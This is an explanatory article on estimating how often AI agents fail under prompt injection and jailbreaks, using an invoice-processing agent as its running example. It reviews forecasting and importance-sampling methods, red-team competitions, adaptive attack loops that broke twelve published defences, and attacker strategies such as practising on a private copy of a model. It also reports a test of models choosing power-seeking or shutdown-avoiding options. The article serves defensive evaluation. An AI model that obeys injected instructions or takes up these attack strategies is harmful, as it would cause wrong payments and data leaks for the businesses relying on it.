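| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The company could forecast that one of the next 100,000 emails will be fairly dangerous, even though it would probably have seen no wrong payments in its test.

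### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

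The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so even if every forecast in that 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, was off by a factor of about 250. The typical error of the forecasts fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

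The direction of an error also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure, while one that is too high can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A rate of 34% is still high for a company that wants to use the forecast as an upper limit.

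Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 outputs per query and counting those that contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. This may be partly because these probabilities were large enough to show up in a few hundred samples, which makes them easier to estimate.

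The researchers also studied failures that nobody was trying to cause. They had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company gives an assistant for sales or medical work, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a harmful option on multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. The researchers acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools, but the result is relevant to ordinary businesses because each one writes its own instructions.

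### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Such a forecast depends on measuring small probabilities, which takes a lot of computation when no single sentence represents the failure. In April 2026, Angell and colleagues first showed how much a test with one answer per query can miss. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' refusals. They compared the single most likely answer with 10,000 sampled answers for each request, and used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

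| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6% but ended ten percentage points apart. Llama looked safer than Qwen up to about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

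Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer even if none had. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes. The judge probably did not make errors that often on every model's answers, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B is low, but a company that samples on this scale should have a person read the answers counted as failures.

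### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers per query is too many for routine testing. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing outputs from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model produces output *y*, *q*(*y*) the probability that the altered model does, and *h*(*y*) the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With *k* outputs drawn from the altered model, the estimated failure rate of the original is:

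$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Each harmful output is weighted by its ratio *p*/*q*. Suppose the invoice agent prepares a fraudulent payment in one run out of 10,000, and an altered version does so in one run out of ten. A thousand runs of the original would most likely produce no fraudulent payments, while a thousand runs of the altered version would produce about 100. If each of those 100 outputs is 1,000 times less likely under the original, each has a weight of 0.001, and the estimated failure rate for the original is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000.

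The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. In practice, it also has to produce them often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the original model can fail in a way that the altered one almost never does, that failure has an enormous ratio *p*/*q*. Most tests will miss the failure and give an estimate that is too low, and the occasional test that catches it will give one that is far too high. An altered model that fails constantly, but always in the same way, is therefore a bad choice.

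Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting the original model's internal activity so that it refused less often. To keep the two versions close, they blended the altered model's predictions with the original's or switched back to the original after the first part of an answer. An automatic search then chose the settings likely to give the steadiest estimates. The method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions.

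That comparison only works for probabilities that plain sampling can measure. If the probability of failure is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries where this happened. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low for the experiment to confirm.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this in September 2026 by choosing events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether particular pieces of text appear in an output. They trained the altered model to produce the event more often while limiting how far it could drift from the original. They tested two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient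 as plain sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate were typically enough to keep 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These results are good evidence that the mathematics works for extremely rare events, but weaker evidence about harmful behaviour, which is harder to define than the presence of a word.

An invoice company that rents its model through a vendor's interface can't use either method without the vendor's help, because both require access to the model's weights. The vendor has the weights but lacks the company's emails, tools and rules. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original, unaltered model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

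The method is also harder to apply to agents. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not reason at length first. An agent may write thousands of words and call tools dozens of times before it prepares a payment, and the ratio *p*/*q* for the whole run is the product of the ratios at every step. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 1% at each of 1,000 steps, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole run differ by a factor of about 20,000. The method extends to agents in principle, but these experiments have not shown that its estimates stay stable over such long runs.

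### When the next input is unlike the last

Even an exact probability of failure for one query is a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion for the original request to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most dangerous rewording.

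To go from single queries to a whole deployment, they used the same branch of statistics as Jones and colleagues. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of queries whose risk is no higher than *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a risk above *τ* is 1 − *F*(*τ*)<sup>n</sup>. They estimated *F* from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the risk in the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because the 70% group was only a little more than twice as large as the 30% group, and because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups.

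All these methods assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only changes in the number of queries, up to about a thousandfold. Ordinary business changes can break the assumption, for instance when the invoice company takes on suppliers in a new country, but the company can then collect recent emails and measure again.

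A forecast based on sampled inputs doesn't cover an attacker who chooses an input because it fails. Sampling from a collection of attacks helps only if attackers keep drawing from that collection, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They add that deliberately searching for bad inputs can find failures too rare to arise in normal use and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A company therefore needs both the forecast for accidents and the search for attacks. On the line in the invoice example, about one email in 2.4 billion would cause a wrong payment half the time. At 1,000 emails a month, such an email would arrive by chance about once every 200,000 years, but someone who has found the right wording can send it the same day.

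## How attackers who adapt change the measured failure rate

Attackers rarely find the right wording on the first try, so they revise it. An adaptive attacker does this systematically, in response to the system's defences and behaviour. Many tests instead use a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks that people wrote before knowing which system the attacks would target. A static set is cheap to run and gives every model the same attacks, but it can make a weak system look safe.

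### Propose, test, score, revise

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most successful attacks on language models share. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, tries them on the target, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and bases the next batch on the best ones. The attacker can be a person or a program. Some programs keep a pool of promising attacks and have a language model vary them, while others train a language model by rewarding it when its attacks work. Programs can also calculate improvements from the target's internal workings, but this requires access to the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable.

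Feedback on failed attempts can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a crafted email has to get past a mail filter, the agent's own training and a second model that reviews payments. If one email in 100 gets past each defence, independently of the others, only one in a million gets past all three. An attacker who can see which defence stopped an email can work on one at a time. That takes about 100 tries per defence, or 300 altogether, provided that changes made to get past one defence don't stop the email from getting past another. Real defences are rarely so easy to separate, and someone who emails an accounts department from outside gets very little feedback.

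A static set has no such loop, so its result is only a lower limit on the worst case. Let *S* be the set, and suppose the attacker in the threat model *T* could have sent everything in it. Then *S* is part of *A<sub>T</sub>*, the set of all inputs within that attacker's reach, and

$$\max_{x \in S} L(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in A_T} L(x)$$

Like any search for failures, an adaptive test gives only a lower limit on how badly a system can fail, but the limit is usually higher and more informative than one from a static test. This limit applies to the worst case, not to the rate at which real attacks succeed. Many real attackers are less skilled than the people whose attacks end up in static test sets, so the success rate of attacks in a static set may be higher or lower than that of real attacks.

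Static attack sets also become less useful over time, because developers can train a model on the published attacks. The model may then resist those attacks but not others, and a test with similar attacks won't reveal the remaining weakness.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden content.

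| How the defence works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions to the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO up to 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign 96%, Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ in every case tested |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | MELON 76% to 95%, DataSentinel bypassed in every case |

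The prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo gives the clearest comparisons, because static results exist for the same tasks. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which was trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that this kind of training had failed for image classifiers years earlier. Training those classifiers on attacks helped only when new attacks were generated during training, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues.

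The MELON defence runs the agent a second time on a hidden task and raises an alarm if the agent repeats its actions. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, while one that knew how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the defence secret would therefore have stopped some attacks, but most would still have succeeded.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario, although the static attacks had failed in all of them. On a subset of scenarios and defences where the researchers also ran an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. Most companies will never face an effort that large, so the 100% does not describe a typical attacker. But a system that passes an automated test may still have failures that a person would find.

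Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results. But they tested each defence on the benchmarks its developers had used, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each try. They asked whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

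All 12 defences also rely on a model to behave as intended or to recognise an attack. The results therefore provide little evidence about fixed rules, such as the invoice company's block on payments to accounts missing from its supplier register.

### A fixed set of attacks from a public competition

One of the better static sets comes from a recurring competition that Gray Swan runs with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the first contest, held in late 2025 with the 41 scenarios mentioned earlier. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37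 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The participants saw the agent's response to each attempt, revised the attack, and requested a verdict when they thought they had succeeded. They requested only 67,634 verdicts, so dividing successes by verdicts instead of attempts would have given a success rate of 12.8%. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest, which suggests that the participants were not running out of ideas.

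The organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and ran this fixed set of 2,679 against all 13 models and two others. An attack's success rate depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A tester who used only the attacks collected from Qwen would have measured a failure rate of zero for Opus 4.5, although people had broken it in about a third of the scenarios.

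A model that was a target in such a contest usually scores worse on the resulting attacks than models that were not. Suppose two invoice agents are equally hard to attack, but contestants have access to only the first. They make 10,000 attempts, and the organisers put the 100 that succeed in a benchmark. When these attacks are rerun on both agents, perhaps 60 work on the first and ten on the second. The first agent now looks six times as vulnerable, only because the benchmark was built from attacks that had already succeeded against it.

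The 60 is plausible, because attacks in the competition that had beaten a Claude or GPT model generally worked on that model again at least half the time. The same effect may account for part of the apparent improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. In the fixed set, 16% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been a target, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been one.

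### Claude Fable 5.1 against the fixed set

The low figures given earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.1% at one attempt and 1.0% within 15, come from a test on a later version of this set, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked across many models, in 37 scenarios. Five of 7,124 runs ended in a successful attack.

Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 4.1% in screen-based tasks, 0.3% in coding and zero in tasks with direct tool calls. The invoice agent's work is most like the last group. That is encouraging, although in the 2025 competition these tasks were the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 4.82% across all the models.

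To correct for the contest effect, Anthropic reports results only for models that were never targets in the competitions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that none of the 1,804 attacks was written for Fable 5.1. Its 1.0% failure rate is therefore for attackers who reuse what worked on other models and never revise it.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained another model to attack those models.

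### Fable 5.1 against a trained attacker

In a harder test, Anthropic used Gray Swan's attack tool Shade in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the tool on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes that flag apparent injected instructions in tool results before the model acts on them. With the probes, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios.

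The two tests use different scenarios, safeguards and numbers of attempts, so 1.0% and 31 of 40 aren't directly comparable. But the extra attempts alone can't explain the gap. At 0.1% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break about 18% of scenarios, or fewer if the scenarios differ in difficulty, whereas the attacker broke 78%.

Fable 5.1 hardly took part in the second test, which explains much of the result. As in the September test of Opus 5, a classifier passed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses here. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.77% of the time. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The figure of 31 of 40 is therefore a fair measure of the product customers would use in these scenarios, but a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

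Fable 5.1's measured failure rate of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, 369 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.8%, or higher if the runs resemble one another. The runs also include only the requests that the classifier let through, so they are not a random sample, and Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the 95% that it blocked.

The same substitution barely changed the success rate on the fixed set, where Opus 4.8 answered about half of the coding requests. One possible reason for the different results is that Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models, so Opus 4.8 may have resembled the targets it was trained against. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

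Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did far better in the coding test. The attacker succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios and in 0.3% of attempts, and no request went to another model. A buyer who simply chose the most advanced model, or who relied on the fixed-set result, would have missed this.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic reported its results in the same September document. The 40 scenarios and the 200 attempts stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence of how much a failure rate depends on the attacker. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of broken scenarios in brackets, for models that reasoned at length before acting.

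| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from under 3% to over 90%. The order of the models also changed, so a ranking based on a weak attacker may not hold against a stronger one. Opus 5 had a lower rate than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but a higher one against the second, stronger attacker. Sonnet 5 kept its lead without the probes but lost it to Fable 5.1 with them on, at least by share of attempts. Turning off Sonnet 5's long reasoning halved its rate against the first attacker, to 0.15%, but doubled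 it against the second, to 40.30%.

Opus 4.8 was substituted for Fable 5.1 on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on one of its responses. The attacker's success rate was therefore roughly 89% against Opus 4.8, compared with zero in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The substitution does not explain all of the attacker's successes, though, because the attacker also succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5.

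A safeguard's measured benefit, like a model's failure rate, depends on the attacker. The probes blocked a smaller share of the stronger attacks. For Opus 5, they cut the first attacker's success rate by 85% and the stronger attacker's by 80%. For Sonnet 5, the reductions were 70% and 19%.

An attacker who adapts does not always do well. Anthropic also ran Shade in 14 screen-based scenarios, again with an attacker that had practised on the test cases. The attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. This is much better evidence of resistance than a test in which old attacks all fail, although a stronger attacker might raise this rate too.

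Anthropic reported later in September that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in its system card. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November. A buyer should ask which attacker was used to measure such improvements. The stronger version of Shade broke Opus 5 in every coding scenario, so a model could do clearly better than Opus 5 and still break in most of them.

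### Whether such attackers are realistic

Anthropic describes the threat model behind the Shade tests as deliberately permissive towards attackers, because real outsiders usually can't practise on the exact system and repeated attempts risk detection. The company considers the stronger version even more permissive, but calls it a useful stress test and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

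The competition's organisers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. This is reasonable for attackers who know less than the participants did and search no harder. It isn't a strict limit, because participants were still finding new successes at the end, and a better attacker could presumably have found more.

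The argument about the number of attempts is weak for any product with many customers. Two hundred strange emails to one accounts department would probably attract attention, but one email to each of 200 companies that use the same agent might not, because each company sees only one. Anthropic notes in the same document that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. Those thousand emails would produce one success on average at a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, and about 93 at 9.26%. If the attacker sends everyone the same text, the results will tend toward either many successes or none.

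An attacker can also make the failed attempts in private. Anyone can subscribe to a widely sold model, and perhaps to the whole invoice agent if it is a standard product. The attacker runs the loop on this copy, with feedback that the real accounts department would never give, and sends only an email that has worked. The vendor may notice the practice, but the invoice company sees only one email, so the attempt rate of 0.1% no longer describes its risk. The better guide is how often a successful attack works a second time, which was at least half the time for the Claude and GPT models in the competition. Those repeats used exactly the same scenario, so the rate for a slightly different workflow would be lower.

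How much lower depends on what the attacker can't copy, and here Anthropic's objection is stronger. An outsider doesn't know the company's suppliers, correspondence or approval rules. Practising on the wrong model can also be useless, as the attacks from Qwen were against Opus 4.5. But some attacks need little knowledge of the target. The competition produced one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and CAISI's attacks from a simulated office also worked in other environments. The Shade results show that practice on older models helps against newer ones, but they are limited evidence about outsiders because the attacker knew all 40 scenarios.

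The lower, fixed-set rate is a reasonable guide to an attacker who reuses known attacks against a company they know nothing about. For a standard agent with thousands of customers and access to money, a company should plan for an attacker who has practised, so the higher Shade results are more relevant. Neither figure predicts how often anyone will attack. The competition's organisers say that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk when agents read thousands of outside messages a day.

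Better evidence may come from contests against real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Gray Swan had repeated its competition several times by August, and that a three-week public bounty now pays people for successful injections against agents in the scaffolds that vendors ship. Participants face the product's own safeguards instead of a simulated setting. They presumably still attack standard installations, without any one customer's data, permissions and rules.

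## How the tools, data and permissions of a workflow change the result

A failure rate describes the model together with its scaffold, the tools and data it can use, and the people who check its work. In the Anthropic tests already described, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in under 1% of attempts on screen-based tasks but in over 90% when the stronger attacker targeted coding tasks. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark of office work, the success rate was 10.0%. The attackers, tools and goals all differed, so none of these rates measures Opus 5 alone.

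### From a crafted email to a wrong payment

A crafted email can do the most damage at the invoice company when the agent reads text that an outsider wrote, can see private data such as the supplier register and years of correspondence, and can take consequential actions such as preparing a payment or sending an email. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that prompt injection is particularly dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for its user.

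For a single email, the chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{action goes through} \mid \text{follow})$$

Suppose the agent reads every email and follows one crafted email in 100, and the clerk who releases payments misses half of the wrong ones. Each crafted email then has a 0.5% chance of causing a wrong payment. A model ten times as resistant would lower that chance to 0.05%, and so would a clerk who misses only one wrong payment in 20. Neither change lowers the worst-case loss, because a crafted email can still lead to a wrong payment. A fixed rule that reduces one of these three probabilities to zero does lower it, whichever model the company uses.

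How far it falls depends on which link the company removes. In a hypothetical case, a wrong payment could cost €200,000 and a leak of supplier records €80,000.

| Change to the workflow | Worst remaining outcome | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Payment to a stranger | €200,000 |
| The agent reads only emails from registered suppliers | Payment to a stranger, if the attacker controls a supplier's mailbox | €200,000 (nothing from other outsiders) |
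| The agent sees only the current invoice and its purchase order | Payment to a stranger | €200,000 |
| The agent cannot send anything outside the company | Payment to a stranger | €200,000 |
| The accounting program blocks accounts missing from the supplier register | Leak of supplier records | €80,000 |
| The agent cannot send anything outside, and the program blocks unknown accounts | Wrong amount paid to a real supplier | The cost of recovering it |

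The worst case is the largest loss an attacker can cause by any route, so closing the most damaging route only lowers it to the loss from the next one. Hiding private data from the agent is a sensible protection against leaks, but it doesn't prevent the €200,000 loss, because the agent can pay a stranger without using that data. The block on unknown accounts can also fail if the agent can edit the supplier register, because an attacker can get it to add the new account first and then prepare the payment.

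Untrusted text can also reach an agent through the company's own records. In *TRUSTFALL* (April 2026), a small test, agents worked with three simulated business systems. One agent approved a $62,000 purchase order because of a forged authorisation in the name field of a user record. Suppliers often provide their own names and addresses, so the invoice company can't assume everything in its register is safe for the agent to read.

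Restrictions may also reduce how much ordinary work an agent completes. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that pass work to one another. With this safeguard, no attack succeeded in one benchmark, but in another the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately.

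### Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings

Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 gave very different results for different tools. These are the results without added safeguards, when the model reasoned at length before acting:

| Setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 attempts |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
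| Browsing websites | 0.29% | 2.06% within 10 attempts |

Added safeguards lowered the screen-based figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. One plausible reason for the high rates is that a screen shows text from many sources at once, and a mouse and keyboard let the agent open anything its user can.

manveerc, in *The Prompt Injection Problem*, points to a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 0% in coding and, on screen-based tasks with safeguards, 8% at one attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. The article concludes that the difference is "the environment, not the model". That is too strong, because the attacker may have differed as well. Anthropic had introduced a stronger version of Shade for screen-based tasks after the previous one stopped succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5 with long reasoning. Against that weaker attacker, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% on screen-based tasks with long reasoning,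 and 7.14% within 200 attempts without it. Much of the gap between 0% and 78.6% could therefore come from the attacker.

The percentages for other models suggest that the coding test had 40 scenarios, as Anthropic's later ones did. If so, by the rule of three, the zero in coding is consistent with a rate of up to about 7% of similar scenarios in which attacks could succeed. The screen-based figures probably overstate the risk in real use. Anthropic notes that its attacker had practised against Claude, that the agent could always find the planted instructions, and that the scenarios were simpler than real work.

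Later models such as Claude Fable 5.1 have much lower attack success rates on screen-based tasks, but progress has been uneven across tools. VentureBeat reported that, before safeguards engaged, attackers succeeded 31% of the time against a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had changed its set of browser tests by then, so the 31% can't be compared directly with the figures for Opus 4.6.

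A safeguard can also be worth changing for reasons other than attack success. In the browser tests without long reasoning, attackers broke one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with Anthropic's older safeguards and three (0.77%) with the newer ones. That difference could easily be chance, and the newer safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use.

### When an outsider can hold a conversation

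An agent that can answer emails, and not just read them, lets an attacker learn from its replies. If the invoice agent can write back to suppliers, an outsider can see its reply, adjust the request and try again in the same email thread.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They tested 15 commercial models, counting two settings of one model separately, with 2,006 single messages each and a total of 6,986 conversation attacks. The attacker was the model's own user, who tried to get it to break its rules. The models had none of the instructions, filters or surrounding software of a finished product, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent that handles invoices.

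| Model | One message | Conversation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

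Failure rates against single messages and in conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and the ranking changed considerably. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate against single messages and the lowest in conversations. A company that compared it with Gemini 3 Pro on single messages alone would pick Gemini, which failed about nine times as often in conversations.

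The study does not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. If both tests had used the same goals, an attacker with several turns could have opened with the message from the single-message test and done at least as well. The lower rates for Amazon's models must therefore come partly from different goals or less effective opening messages, and some of the increases for other models may too. The study is good evidence that a single-message score poorly predicts a model's failure rate under conversational attack, but weaker evidence that conversation itself adds 55 points to that rate.

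Small differences in the conversation results may also be due to chance, because each model had only about 97 conversations and the researchers counted several attacks in each one. The five Claude models ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%, which is too close to rank them with much confidence.

Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, with the rest of the test unchanged, cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.30% to 43.47%. Changing models often makes less difference than this, yet a customer may not know which setting a vendor has chosen.

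Long reasoning can also make attacks more or less likely to succeed, depending on the task. In Anthropic's February tests, it lowered the success rate of single attack attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding, but raised the rate from 19.0% to 41.8% on screen-based tasks. The invoice company would have to test the setting with its own tools.

In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model and mentions its own product, AI Defense. Cisco profits if readers agree, but David C made a similar recommendation for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell such a product.

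### Attacks hidden in office work

FrontierBreach comes closer to the invoice company's situation because its agents do long office tasks with harmful instructions hidden in the material. PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with a defence in the *PIArena* comparison, built it by adding attacks to GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The company modelled the attacks on ones its researchers had found in the real world. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating other systems.

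PromptArmor checks success with what it calls deterministic verification. This generally means using a fixed test to find evidence of the harmful action, such as a file that has left the system, instead of having a language model judge the result. Such a test is repeatable, but it counts only the outcomes its designers anticipated.

Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. One model has been added since, and success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate was 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

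PromptArmor says it ran every model at medium effort and set *k* at 5. Reasoning settings can change attack rates a lot, so the ranking might differ at high or low effort. All the published percentages fit 210 results per model, which could be 42 scenarios with five runs each. If so, runs of the same scenario probably have similar results, which would make the true margins of error wider than the published ones. Even the published margins are too wide to distinguish Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%, plus or minus 2.2 points) from Gemini 4 Argon (4.3%, plus or minus 2.9 points).

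The company advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it had a commercial reason to look for attacks that work. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding failures but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary malicious email succeeds.

Other vendors' tests of office agents have given higher rates. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), who work for the software company StackOne, tested eight models in June with attacks hidden in 24 business services, including Gmail and Salesforce. Without a protective filter, between 32% and 81% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. In August, Cohen and Segal (2026) reported in *ENT-IPI Bench* that each of eight models failed in most of 147 scenarios. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement by November, but the scenarios, tools and attacks changed too. All three are described as tests of office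 agents, but none of them necessarily predicts a particular company's failure rate.

### Failures without an attacker

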